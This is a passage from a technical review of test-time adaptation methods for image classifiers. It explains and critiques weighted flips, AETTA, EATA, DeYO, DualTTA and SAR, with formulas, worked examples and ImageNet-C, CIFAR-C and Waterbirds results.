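Press and colleagues instead use adaptation itself as a measuring device. If a model is accurate on a dataset, its features usually form clear clusters from the start, so entropy minimization has little to rearrange and few predictions change. Poorly clustered data produce many changes. Their method, weighted flips, works as follows:

1. Classify 1,000 test images, and record the predicted class and the confidence for each.
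2. Adapt the model for 1,000 steps with RDumb, a method that returns to the source weights every 1,000 steps.
3. Classify the same images again, and mark each one whose predicted class has changed.
4. Add up the confidence percentiles of the marked images.

The formula is

WF = Σ_i 1_flip(i) · c_i

where 1_flip(i) is 1 if image i changed class and 0 otherwise, and c_i is the percentile of the model's initial confidence in that image. A change in a confident prediction therefore counts for more than a change in a hesitant one.

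A fitted curve converts the sum into an accuracy. For a ResNet-50, Press and colleagues obtained

accuracy (%) = 0.00036 WF² − 0.32 WF + 75.66

using labelled ImageNet validation images and some corruptions that they left out of the tests. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images change class and their average percentile is 0.5. The sum is then 100, and the estimated accuracy is about 47%.

Over 23 datasets, the estimates missed the true accuracy by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for the next best method. The errors were between 2.1 and 5.4 points even on the styles of ImageNet-D. The same curve worked for other networks without refitting.

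The largest errors were on ImageNet-A (21.6 points) and NINCO (18.1 points). ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because a standard ResNet-50 gets them all wrong, and NINCO consists of images from classes that aren't in ImageNet. The true accuracy on both is essentially zero, so the method estimated it at around 20%. Stable predictions indicate that the clusters are firm, but the clusters can still have the wrong labels. The method could overestimate the accuracy of a model that confidently mistakes landbirds for waterbirds for the same reason.

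Weighted flips also estimate the accuracy of the source model, not the adapted one. For the group-normalized ResNet-50, even a perfect estimate would have been higher for fog than for pixelation, wrongly suggesting that pixelation was the riskier corruption.

#### AETTA

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the adapted model's accuracy on each new batch using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network's intermediate outputs. It compares the model's normal prediction for each picture with its predictions in several dropout runs, and averages the share that disagree. If the model is well calibrated and the dropout runs behave like independently trained models, this average equals the error rate.

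Collapse breaks the calibration assumption. A model that is certain every picture shows a gull gives that answer in the dropout runs too, so disagreement is low and the estimated accuracy is high. Lee and colleagues therefore scale the disagreement up when the predictions are concentrated on a few classes:

estimated error = (E_avg / E_max)^(−α) × disagreement

E_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and the dropout runs, E_max is ln C, and α is 3. When the predictions are spread evenly across the classes, the factor is 1. If E_avg is half of E_max, the factor is 2³ = 8, and a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 40%.

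For Tent, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 6.9 on CIFAR-100-C and 6.1 on ImageNet-C. An earlier estimator that uses disagreement without the correction was off by 18.7, 40.1 and 70.6 points. Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset the model, doing so after a sudden or sustained drop. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points and outperformed a method that was given the times at which the corruption changed.

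The accuracy of the estimates depends on the adaptation method. With EATA, which skips unreliable images, the estimates on CIFAR-100-C were off by 20.2 points, and two of the four competing estimators were more accurate.

The formula also has weaknesses. It treats concentrated predictions as a sign of failure, but in a class-ordered stream a perfect classifier would give every image in a batch the same label. Any small disagreement between dropout runs would then produce a large estimated error. In a complete collapse, the dropout runs may all agree, which makes the estimated error zero however large the factor is.

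Lee and colleagues tested AETTA only on corruptions. On Waterbirds, a model may label a landbird in front of a lake "waterbird" in every dropout run and make the opposite mistake on waterbirds in woods, which keeps its predictions balanced between the two classes. Disagreement would then be low and the correction factor close to 1, so AETTA would not detect the errors.

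## Filtering out unreliable samples with EATA and DeYO

An accuracy estimate for a whole dataset or batch can help someone decide whether to adapt a model at all. Sample filtering makes that decision for each picture, so the model still classifies them all but learns only from those that appear reliable. Niu, Wu and colleagues introduced the best-known version, EATA, in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), and several later methods build on it. Like Tent, EATA minimizes entropy by adjusting only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers.

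### EATA, step by step

For each batch of test pictures, EATA does the following:

1. Classify every picture and compute the entropy E of each prediction.
2. Discard the pictures whose entropy is E₀ or more, where E₀ = 0.4 × ln C.
3. Give each remaining picture a weight of exp(E₀ − E).
4. Discard the pictures whose predictions closely resemble a running average of earlier ones.
5. Update the scales and shifts to lower the weighted entropy of the pictures that are left, plus a penalty for moving important weights away from their source values.

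The threshold and the weights are meant to reduce errors. The comparison with the running average saves computation, and the penalty limits forgetting, which here means losing accuracy on clean images.

For ImageNet, the threshold is 0.4 × ln 1000 = 2.76. A prediction split evenly among 16 classes has about this entropy, so the filter still admits fairly uncertain predictions. A prediction just under the threshold gets a weight of about 1, one with an entropy of 1 gets 5.8, and a nearly certain one gets almost 15.8.

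These weights partly offset the entropy gradient's tendency to vanish when the model is certain. When two classes compete, the gradient is 32 times as large at a leading probability of 0.82 as at 0.999. Weighting reduces this ratio to about 20, so the most confident predictions still contribute little.

The comparison in step 4 uses the cosine between a picture's list of probabilities p and the running average m:

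cos(p, m) = p · m / (|p| |m|)

EATA discards the picture if the cosine is at least ε, which is 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. It then updates the average to 0.1 ȳ + 0.9 m, where ȳ is the mean prediction over the pictures it has just learned from. The reasoning is that pictures with similar predictions produce similar gradients, so learning from all of them takes time and adds little.

The cosine test probably also limits prediction skew, although Niu and colleagues introduced it to save computation. If "geyser" starts to dominate the running average of predictions, the test excludes further confident geyser predictions from the update because they resemble that average. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a group-normalized ResNet-50 on severity-5 fog, with images arriving one at a time. Accuracy collapsed to 1.4% with Tent but reached 41.6% with EATA.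 The entropy threshold may account for part of that difference.

The penalty in step 5 adds up the squared change in each adapted weight θ_i from its source value θ_i°, multiplied by the weight's importance ω_i:

R = Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²

Each weight's importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. EATA estimates it once, before adaptation, from a set of clean, unlabelled images. It uses the source model's predicted class as the label, computes the gradient of the usual training loss for each image, and averages the squared gradients.

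The full loss is the weighted entropy plus λR, with λ = 2,000 for ImageNet. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 2 to the loss if its importance is 0.1, but only 0.02 if its importance is 0.001. Adaptation can change the unimportant weights almost freely. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 clean images and found that 300 were enough for stable results, whereas Tent needs none.

### What each part contributes

Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time for a batch-normalized ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise:

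| Version | Error at level 3 (%) | Pictures learned from | Error at level 5 (%) | Pictures learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 45.3 | 50,000 | 71.6 | 50,000 |
| With entropy threshold and weights | 43.0 | 37,943 | 65.7 | 26,694 |
| With cosine test as well | 42.6 | 29,051 | 65.0 | 19,121 |

The threshold and weights account for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. The cosine test mainly reduces the number of pictures used to update the model. The saving in time is proportionally smaller because the model still has to classify every picture. At level 5, a full run took 102 seconds with EATA and 113 with Tent.

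The Fisher penalty does not raise accuracy on corrupted images. Averaged over the 15 corruptions at level 5, accuracy was 47.8% with the penalty and 48.1% without it. The penalty helps when the corruptions follow one another and the model never resets. After the first three corruptions, Tent's accuracy had fallen rapidly towards zero on both corrupted and clean images, while EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level. Press and colleagues report that EATA was the only adaptation method that did not degrade in earlier tests on long streams, and they identify this penalty as the feature that distinguishes it from the others.

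In the standard test, a batch-normalized ResNet-50 adapts to each severity-5 corruption separately, with the images in random order. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* gives average accuracies of 18.0% for the source model, 43.1% for Tent and 47.8% for EATA. EATA's gain over Tent was largest for reduced contrast, where Niu and colleagues measured 25.1% with Tent and 44.3% with EATA. In their mixed stream of all 15 corruptions at severity 5, EATA reached 26.6%, while Tent fell to 2.3%.

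Filtering helps little when data is scarce. On Gaussian noise at level 5, EATA's lead over Tent was 1.1 points with 256 images and 6.7 points with 10,000. Filtering also can't repair unreliable batch statistics. With one image per batch, Tent and EATA without the penalty both scored 0.1%.

#### Evidence for the entropy threshold

Niu and colleagues based the threshold on a preliminary study with Gaussian noise at level 3. They sorted the test images by entropy, ran Tent on only those with the lowest or highest entropy, and measured accuracy on the full set. Low-entropy images contributed more to adaptation than high-entropy ones, and including images with very high entropy could lower accuracy.

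They then varied the threshold from 0.20 to 0.55 times ln 1000 on Gaussian noise at level 5. Factors between 0.4 and 0.5 (thresholds of 2.76 to 3.45) gave the best results. They attribute the poorer results below this range to having too few images to learn from, and those above it to harmful gradients. Gaussian noise is also one of the 15 corruptions in their main test, so they chose the threshold partly on labelled test data.

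The weights are all greater than 1, which has a similar effect to a larger learning rate and complicates the comparison with Tent. Niu and colleagues therefore reran Tent with learning rates 4, 8 and 10 times as large. At level 3, the best of these reduced Tent's error from 45.3% to 43.9%, about half of EATA's improvement. At level 5, every increase made Tent worse. A larger learning rate therefore explains some of EATA's gain under milder noise but not its gain under severe noise.

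*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* tests the threshold and the weights separately in an ablation. Averaged over the severity-5 corruptions, the threshold alone raised Tent's accuracy from 43.1% to 44.3%. The weights alone raised it to 45.9%, even though the model still learned from every image. Using both gave about 47.4%. Much of the gain that papers credit to filtering out bad images therefore comes from giving more weight to confident ones.

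### Whether low-entropy pictures are necessary

This evidence seems to conflict with Press and colleagues' experiments, in which Tent kept most of its gain when they excluded many of the low-entropy images. Both groups used Gaussian noise at level 3, so the type of shift can't explain the disagreement.

Both findings can hold because the two groups tested different things. Niu and colleagues compared how much the model learns from low-entropy images and from high-entropy ones. Press and colleagues tested whether the model can manage without the low-entropy images. If most images carry similar information about the noise, the low-entropy ones can be the most useful and still be replaceable.

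The size of EATA's gain supports this reading. At level 3, the source model's error was 72.4%. Tent reduced it to 45.3% without selecting samples, and EATA reduced it to 42.6%, so about nine tenths of the total improvement didn't depend on selection.

The claim that very uncertain pictures do harm is harder to reconcile with the results of Press and colleagues. After they removed the correctly classified pictures, the rest had an average entropy well above EATA's threshold of 2.76, yet Tent still learned from them. Most pictures above the threshold are therefore unlikely to be harmful under this corruption.

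Part of the explanation may be that a picture's entropy changes during adaptation. *POEM* (2025) reports that some pictures start above the entropy threshold and fall below it after the model updates. Its method repeats prediction and selection several times on the same batch to include these pictures. Many initially uncertain pictures could have become more certain in the same way during Press and colleagues' 1,000-step runs.

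The two findings conflict only if filtering works by supplying mostly correct labels. Niu and colleagues suggest instead that uncertain predictions produce biased gradients, but they measured only the resulting accuracy.

### The cost of discarding pictures

Seto and colleagues found that when images arrive one at a time, EATA updates a group-normalized ResNet-50 on only about 20% of them under ImageNet-C's severity-5 Gaussian noise. Most predictions start above the entropy threshold, so adaptation is slow at first. Depending on the order of the images, the model may never train on some classes.

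They describe EATA's filter as a loss that equals the entropy up to the threshold and is constant above it. A constant loss has no gradient, so the pictures above the threshold have no effect. Their own method, REALM, replaces this with a loss that keeps rising but flattens gradually. Differentiating it gives each picture a weight proportional to

w(E) = (1 + E / (s(2 − α)))^(α/2 − 1)

Here s sets the scale of the curve and α sets its shape. On ImageNet, s starts at 2.76 and α at 0.15. With these starting values, a completely certain prediction has a relative weight of 1, a prediction at EATA's threshold has 0.67, and the most uncertain prediction possible has 0.45. REALM adjusts s and α during adaptation and keeps EATA's cosine test.

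On ImageNet-C at severity level 5, the group-normalized ResNet-50 averaged 30.6% accuracy without adaptation, 36.5% with EATA and 37.8% with REALM. A smaller network on CIFAR-10-C reached 73.3% with EATA and 77.5% with REALM. EATA did better than REALM on one of the four network designs that Seto and colleagues compared under Gaussian noise, but the averages agree with Press and colleagues' finding that images the model is uncertain about contain useful information.

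A filter can also be so strict that adaptation nearly stops. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran their own version of EATA on CIFAR-10-C, and its accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from the accuracy with re-estimated statistics alone. They conclude that reliability filtering can leave entropy minimization with little effect.

Their settings offer a simpler explanation. They used a cosine limit of 0.05 and a penalty strength of 2,000, which Niu and colleagues chose for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues used 0.4 and 1. If the running average is spread evenly over C classes, every prediction has a cosine of at least 1/√C, which is 0.032 for 1,000 classes but 0.316 for ten. A limit of 0.05 would therefore exclude nearly every CIFAR-10 picture once the average was roughly even. With their own settings, Niu and colleagues learned from about 8,150 of every 10,000 pictures and got a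 slightly lower error than Tent, 19.7% against 20.2%.

### When an entropy filter must fail

Tuning the threshold can't help if entropy ranks the pictures in the wrong order. Suppose a model's accuracies on the four quarters of a test set, from lowest to highest entropy, are 30%, 50%, 60% and 70%. These numbers are invented, but on the worst group in Waterbirds, the unadapted model was also least accurate in the lowest-entropy quarter. The table shows the share of pictures kept by a filter that would have correct predicted labels, both for these accuracies and for the same accuracies in reverse order.

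| Pictures kept | Accuracy rises with entropy (%) | Accuracy falls with entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-entropy quarter | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Lowest two quarters | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| Lowest three quarters | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| All | 52.5 | 52.5 |

When accuracy rises with entropy, the model gets less accurate labels with any threshold than with no filter, and stricter thresholds lower label accuracy further. Overall accuracy is 52.5% in both columns, so you can't tell from the source accuracy which case applies.

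EATA's weights make the problem worse. If the quarters have entropies of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, EATA discards the last quarter and gives the other three weights of about 9.6, 3.5 and 1.3. The weighted share of correct labels is then about 38%, compared with 46.7% for the same three quarters without weights.

Adaptation can work even when few of the labels are correct, as the exclusion experiments showed under noise. On Waterbirds, however, the confident errors share a misleading background, so a filter needs information beyond entropy.

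### DeYO's patch-shuffling test

DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", is the method that *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* proposes in response. It checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape by breaking up the shape and classifying the picture again:

1. Classify the original picture x and record the predicted class ŷ and its probability.
2. Cut the picture into a grid of 4 × 4 patches and shuffle them to make x′.
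3. Classify x′ and record the probability it gives to the same class ŷ.
4. Subtract the new probability from the original one. The paper calls the result the pseudo-label probability difference, or PLPD.

PLPD(x) = p(x)_ŷ − p(x′)_ŷ

DeYO updates the model on an image only if the prediction's entropy is below one threshold and its PLPD is above another. PLPD thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best on ImageNet-C.

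For example, suppose a model gives a picture of a duck in a forest a 0.90 probability of being a "waterbird", and this falls to 0.30 when the picture's patches are shuffled. The large drop suggests that the prediction depended on the duck's outline, so DeYO keeps the picture. A landbird on a lake also gets 0.90 for "waterbird", but its shuffled patches still show water, so the probability falls only to 0.85. DeYO discards this picture, even though the two original predictions have the same entropy.

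Each picture that passes both tests gets the weight exp(E₀ − E) + exp(PLPD), where E₀ is a constant, so the weight is largest for confident predictions that depend strongly on shape. The PLPD test requires one extra classification per picture but no extra gradient computation.

The researchers also tried shuffling individual pixels, which destroys the background along with the object, and covering the centre of the picture, which can miss an object near the edge. Shuffling patches gave the best accuracy.

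#### Results on ImageNet-C

In the standard severity-5 test, DeYO averaged 48.6% accuracy and EATA 47.8%. DeYO was ahead on 14 of the 15 corruptions, but usually by about a point or less. Noise and blur don't create a strong misleading cue, so a filter designed to detect one makes less difference. DeYO's gains are larger on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST.

The test does improve the selection under noise. For Gaussian noise at level 5, the researchers used the model before adaptation to sort 50,000 pictures by both criteria:

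| Entropy | PLPD | Share of pictures (%) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 84.2 | 9.9 |
| High | High | 3.0 | 33.7 |
| Low | Low | 2.9 | 33.5 |
| Low | High | 9.9 | 49.1 |

An entropy threshold alone would keep the two low-entropy groups, whose combined accuracy is about 46%. Adding the PLPD test raises this to 49.1%, so the model still misclassifies about half of the images that pass both tests.

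As with EATA, the weights improve accuracy more than the filters do in this test. Average accuracy was 44.7% with both filters but no weights, only 1.6 points above Tent. It was 47.1% with both weights but no filter, and 48.6% with the complete method.

#### The assumption about shape

DeYO assumes that shape reliably indicates the class and that misleading cues survive shuffling. These assumptions suit a photo of a bird against a lake, because small patches of water still look like water. They are less suitable when texture identifies the class. In microscope images of tissue, for example, a correct prediction may depend on fine patterns that shuffling leaves intact, and DeYO would then discard a useful image.

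DeYO can also make the opposite error. If a model relies on a misleading feature with a large-scale layout, such as a shoreline across the background, shuffling destroys that feature too. The probability drops sharply, so DeYO keeps the picture even though the prediction didn't depend on the bird.

Despite these limits, the 2026 paper *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* still uses DeYO's combination of tests to select samples.

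### DualTTA and learning from likely errors

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) argues that DeYO uses too little data and still selects many wrong predictions. It reports that DeYO adapts on about 14% of ImageNet-C images, and that only 60–70% of the images DeYO selects across the paper's datasets help adaptation.

They count an image as helpful if its predicted label is correct. This measure is questionable because misclassified images can help under noise, and correctly classified images can do harm when the background is misleading. The share of images that a filter keeps also depends on the model and changes during adaptation. Nguyen and colleagues report that EATA uses 11.7% of ImageNet-C images, whereas it used about half in Niu and colleagues' own runs at severity level 5.

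Their alternative, DualTTA, adds a check for whether a prediction survives a superficial change. It first repeats DeYO's patch shuffling, which should change a sound prediction. It then randomly alters the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early or middle layer. This imitates a change of colour, contrast or texture, and should leave a sound prediction mostly unchanged. For each alteration, DualTTA measures the drop in the predicted class's probability and sorts the pictures into two groups:

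- **Likely correct:** the drop is above 0.4 after shuffling and below 0.7 after the change of style.
- **Likely incorrect:** the drop is below 0.4 after shuffling and above 0.7 after the change of style.

DualTTA ignores pictures that fit neither description. It lowers entropy on the likely correct group and raises it on the likely incorrect one:

loss = Σ_correct a(x) E(x) − 0.5 Σ_incorrect b(x) E(x)

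The weights a(x) and b(x) are larger for confident predictions, and a(x) also depends on the two probability drops. Raising entropy on a confident error lowers the probability the model assigns to the wrong class, without requiring the correct label.

On 50,000 images with impulse noise, Nguyen and colleagues found that 71% of the predictions labeled likely correct were right and 82% of those labeled likely incorrect were wrong. DualTTA used 25.8% of the ImageNet-C images, almost twice DeYO's share. Raising entropy on likely errors adds only a little accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5% on PACS and from 61.5% to 61.1% on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles.

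In their severity-5 ImageNet-C tests, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Tent (%) | EATA (%) | DeYO (%) | DualTTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 38.8 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 20.9 | 45.4 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Vision transformer | 53.0 | 62.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 |

These figures don't show that DualTTA is better than the earlier methods at their best. Its 44.5% accuracy with batch normalization is below the 47.8% and 48.6% that *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports for EATA and DeYO. The set-ups clearly differ, because Nguyen and colleagues list an average of only 0.8% for the unadapted batch-normalized network, instead of the usual 18.0%. They also used twice the learning rate that Niu and colleagues used for the ResNets. In their own comparison, EATA, which has a simpler filter, was still the most accurate method on the group-normalized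 ResNet-50.

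## Sharpness-aware entropy minimization with SAR

SAR, short for "sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization", combines an entropy filter with a training step meant to limit the damage from harmful images that the filter misses. Niu and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after concluding from a spike in the gradient norm that certain noisy images make a model collapse.

### Low entropy with a large gradient

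A threshold on entropy is easier to set than a limit on gradient size, because entropy has a fixed range. The normal size of a gradient differs between networks and between corruptions, so a limit that suits one case fails in another, whether it is used to skip images with large gradients or to cap the gradients.

Niu and colleagues therefore compared each image's entropy with its gradient norm. An entropy threshold of 0.4 × ln C, the same as EATA's, removed many of the images with large gradients, along with others whose predictions were too uncertain. Most of the remaining images had small gradients, but some had large gradients despite their low entropy, and no entropy threshold can separate these from the rest.

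A picture can have low entropy and still produce a large gradient, because "low" on ImageNet means anything below 2.76. That range includes the intermediate confidences where the entropy gradient peaks. The gradient on the weights also depends on how much the picture's logits change when those weights change, which entropy doesn't measure.

Niu and colleagues tested gradient clipping on a vision transformer, using images with severity-5 shot noise presented in class order. A tight cap (0.001 on each gradient component, or 0.1 on the gradient norm) prevented collapse but barely improved on the source model. With a looser cap (0.005 or 1.0), the model collapsed. SAR reached 47.6% accuracy on this corruption, compared with 6.7% for the source model.

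### The objective and one update

SAR looks for weights whose entropy stays low even after a small move in the worst direction. Let Θ stand for the weights that SAR adapts and E(x; Θ) for the entropy of the prediction on picture x. The objective is

min over Θ of S(x) × max over |ε| ≤ ρ of E(x; Θ + ε)

S(x) is 1 if the image passes the entropy filter and 0 otherwise. The inner maximum is the highest entropy within a distance ρ = 0.05 of the current weights. It is well above E at a sharp location, where entropy rises steeply nearby, and close to E at a flat one. A large, misguided step should change the loss less where the surroundings are flat.

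Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAR treats the entropy as a straight slope over this short distance. With g for the gradient of E at Θ,

E(x; Θ + ε) ≈ E(x; Θ) + ε · g

The product ε · g is largest when ε points along g and has the full length ρ:

ε̂ = ρ g / |g|

The worst-case entropy is then about E + ρ|g|, so the objective favours weights where both the entropy and its gradient are small.

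One update runs as follows:

1. Classify the picture and compute its entropy. This prediction counts, whatever happens next.
2. Skip the update if the entropy is above the threshold.
3. Compute the gradient g.
4. Move the weights by ε̂, a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises entropy fastest.
5. Compute the gradient again at the displaced weights.
6. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step with the gradient from step 5.

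Suppose SAR adapts only two weights and g is (3, 4), which has length 5. Then ε̂ is (0.03, 0.04), and adding it to the weights should raise the entropy by about 0.25. If the gradient at the displaced weights is (5, 4), SAR changes the original weights by −η × (5, 4). This update treats ε̂ as fixed, although it depends on Θ, because including that dependence would require second derivatives.

Like Tent, SAR adapts only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers, but it freezes them in the last of four layer groups in a ResNet-50 and in the last three blocks of the transformer. According to Niu and colleagues, these deeper layers are more sensitive and matter more to the original model.

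Each SAR update needs two gradient computations, but the filter keeps the total running time down. Of 50,000 images with Gaussian noise at level 5, SAR used only 12,710 to update a group-normalized ResNet-50. The run took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent and 114 for EATA.

### Resetting a collapsed model

SAR also has a fallback for runs that collapse anyway. It keeps a moving average of the entropy at the displaced weights, and each update adds 90% of the old average to 10% of the new value. If the average falls below 0.2, SAR resets the adapted weights to their source values.

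An entropy of 0.2 means giving one class a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, which is unusually certain for a 1,000-class model on heavily corrupted images. If the average is 1.5 when the model becomes completely certain, the reset happens 20 updates later.

Low entropy alone can't distinguish a collapsed model from one that is confidently right. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) instead average the logits over a batch, convert the average into probabilities, and reset when these are more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. A model that is confident about many different classes would not trigger a reset. The method resets only the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the concentration is further above normal, so the model keeps some of what it has learned.

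### What each part contributes

Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on ImageNet-C at severity level 5, with images in class order. The accuracies are averages over the 15 corruptions:

| Version | ResNet-50, group norm (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization alone | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| With entropy filter | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| With sharpness-aware step as well | 37.0 | 54.5 |
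| With reset as well | 37.0 | 58.2 |

The sharpness-aware step made a large difference on a few corruptions and almost none on the others. With the ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on fog from 2.4% to 49.3%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 3.1% to 18.7%, but it changed by less than one point on brightness, contrast, pixelation, JPEG artefacts and the three types of noise. With the transformer, over half of the gain came from shot noise, where accuracy rose from 35.7% to 47.6%. The step therefore seems to prevent some collapses but does little for a run that is already stable.

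The exact distance ρ isn't critical unless it is too small. On shot noise, the transformer's accuracy stayed between 47.2% and 47.7% for ρ from 0.03 to 0.1, but fell to 40.3% at 0.01.

The reset's 3.7-point gain with the transformer came entirely from two corruptions. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost, while the other 13 results were unchanged. The filter and the sharpness-aware step together did not prevent collapse on these two corruptions, and the model recovered because it restarted from the source weights.

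Restarting also helps simpler methods. Adding the same reset to Tent raised the transformer's average accuracy from 47.3% to 52.3%, closing nearly half of SAR's lead over Tent. With the ResNet-50, the reset raised Tent's average only from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the source accuracy of 30.6%.

The frozen layers matter too, though the ablation doesn't list them as a component. With all 15 corruptions mixed together, the ResNet-50 reached 33.5% accuracy with entropy minimization alone, compared with 13.4% for Tent. Both minimize plain entropy, so the frozen layers probably explain most of this gap. The filter then raised accuracy to 38.1%, and the sharpness-aware step to 38.2%. *Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 paper by Niu and colleagues, starts the same ablation from Tent's 13.4%, which makes the filter appear responsible for the whole improvement.

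### Comparison with Tent and EATA

Niu and colleagues designed SAR for three conditions in which Tent often fails: streams sorted by class, images that arrive one at a time, and mixtures of corruptions. They report no SAR results for batch-normalized networks, because all three conditions distort the batch statistics. The accuracies for the other two networks were:

| Test | Network | Source (%) | Tent (%) | EATA (%) | SAR (%) |
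|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class order, level 5 | ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Class order, level 5 | Vision transformer | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| One image at a time, level 5 | ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6 | 21.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| One image at a time, level 5 | Vision transformer | 29.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| Mixed corruptions, level 5 | ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
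| Mixed corruptions, level 5 | Vision transformer | 29.9 | 16.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| Mixed corruptions, level 3 | ResNet-50, group norm | 54.0 | 33.1 | 56.1 | 57.4 |
| Mixed corruptions, level 3 | Vision transformer | 53.8 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

SAR beat Tent in every row and EATA in all but one. Its lead over EATA was largest, at 9.7 points, when the transformer received one image at a time, and small on mixed corruptions. EATA did better when the ResNet-50 received one image at a time, mainly because of fog, where EATA reached 41.6% and SAR 25.7%. SAR also doesn't need the clean images that EATA uses to compute its penalty.

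Two details of the set-up weaken the comparison. In the tests with one image at a time, SAR used twice the learning rate of Tent and EATA. Niu and colleagues report EATA's entropy threshold as 0.1 × ln 1000 in the 2023 paper but as 0.4 × ln 1000 in *Adapt in the Wild*, for the same results. If the lower value is correct, EATA ran with a much stricter filter than usual.

SAR also lowered accuracy on some corruptions, which the averages don't show. With test images in class order, it reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy on elastic distortion, which warps the picture locally, from 18.7% to 7.1%. Tent reached 6.6% and EATA 24.5%. On snow, SAR reduced accuracy from 40.4% to 23.9%, with large differences between runs. Accuracy also fell by about two points on frost and half a point on defocus blur. SAR improved the transformer's accuracy on all 15 corruptions.

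The reset did not help the ResNet-50 on elastic distortion. *Adapt in the Wild* reports that the reset was triggered only three times in all of SAR's experiments, and according to the ablations, those were in the transformer's runs on snow and frost. The ResNet-50's average entropy evidently stayed above 0.2 while its accuracy fell by more than half, so a model can fail badly without becoming confident enough to trigger the reset.

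### Flat regions and wrong gradients

The case for SAR assumes that large gradients from noisy images cause collapse. Nielen and colleagues' experiments count against this assumption, because images with small initial gradients led to collapse just as readily. SAR's gains show that the method often works, but not that it works for this reason.

Flatness limits how much a wrong step changes the entropy, but it doesn't make the step right. In the two-feature model of Waterbirds, Tent's update from the landbird on water moves the weights along the picture's features, (−0.5, 0.8), with a strength of 0.215. SAR's displacement lowers the logit from 1.90 to 1.85, which raises the strength to 0.217. The direction stays the same because, in a linear model, every gradient from this picture points along its features. SAR would therefore strengthen the reliance on background about 1% faster than Tent.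 In a deep network, the displacement can also change the gradient's direction, but nothing in the objective would turn it towards the correct class.

The entropy loss can also be flat around a collapsed model. Suppose a model labels every picture "gull" with a very large lead over the other classes. Moving the weights by 0.05 hardly reduces its certainty, so even the highest nearby entropy is close to zero. The sharpness-aware objective is then as low for this model as for one that is certain and always right. SAR can make a model less likely to collapse, but once it has collapsed, only the reset can restore it.

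Niu and colleagues plotted the entropy around the adapted weights and found a wider low-entropy region after SAR than after Tent, which confirms that SAR finds flatter solutions. Because they plotted entropy rather than accuracy, the plots can't show that flatness caused the better predictions.

Research on ordinary training with wrong labels also casts doubt on flatness as the explanation. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained models on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the training labels wrong. The best test accuracy was 17% higher with sharpness-aware minimization than without it. But that accuracy came in the middle of training, long before the loss settled, so the flatness of the final solution can't explain the gain.

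Baek and colleagues then split each gradient into the part that depends on the prediction error and the part that describes how the network's output responds to its weights. Displacing the weights only for the response part preserved nearly all of the benefit, while displacing them only for the error part preserved little. In a simple two-layer network, the response part acts like a penalty on large activations and last-layer weights. This penalty keeps the loss on correctly learned examples from vanishing, so they continue to influence training.

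*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (Luong, Nguyen and Tran, 2024) gives a complementary explanation. When gradients from wrong labels dominate a direction, sharpness-aware training amplifies the gradients from correct labels more, which slows memorization of the wrong labels.

These explanations may not apply to SAR. Baek and colleagues' analysis assumes that most labels are correct and that the network learns those examples first. Entropy minimization gives a confident error the same low loss as a confident correct answer, and under severe noise most predictions are wrong. Random label errors also tend to cancel out, whereas a quarter of the fog images pushed the ResNet-50 towards the same wrong class.

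How SAR computes the displacement may also matter. Baek and colleagues report that sharpness-aware training helps most when each example gets its own displacement, and that a single displacement for the whole batch brings no gain in practice unless the batch is small. The code released by Niu, Wu and colleagues passes whole batches to a standard sharpness-aware optimizer, which suggests that SAR computes one displacement for up to 64 images.

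### SAR² and the features behind the predictions

*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR to SAR², which adds penalties on the two warning signs that Niu and colleagues had found in the features, inequity (a lean of the average features towards one class) and redundancy. The formula for redundancy is

R = (1 / (D − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} c_ij²

Here D is the number of features and c_ij is the correlation between features i and j.

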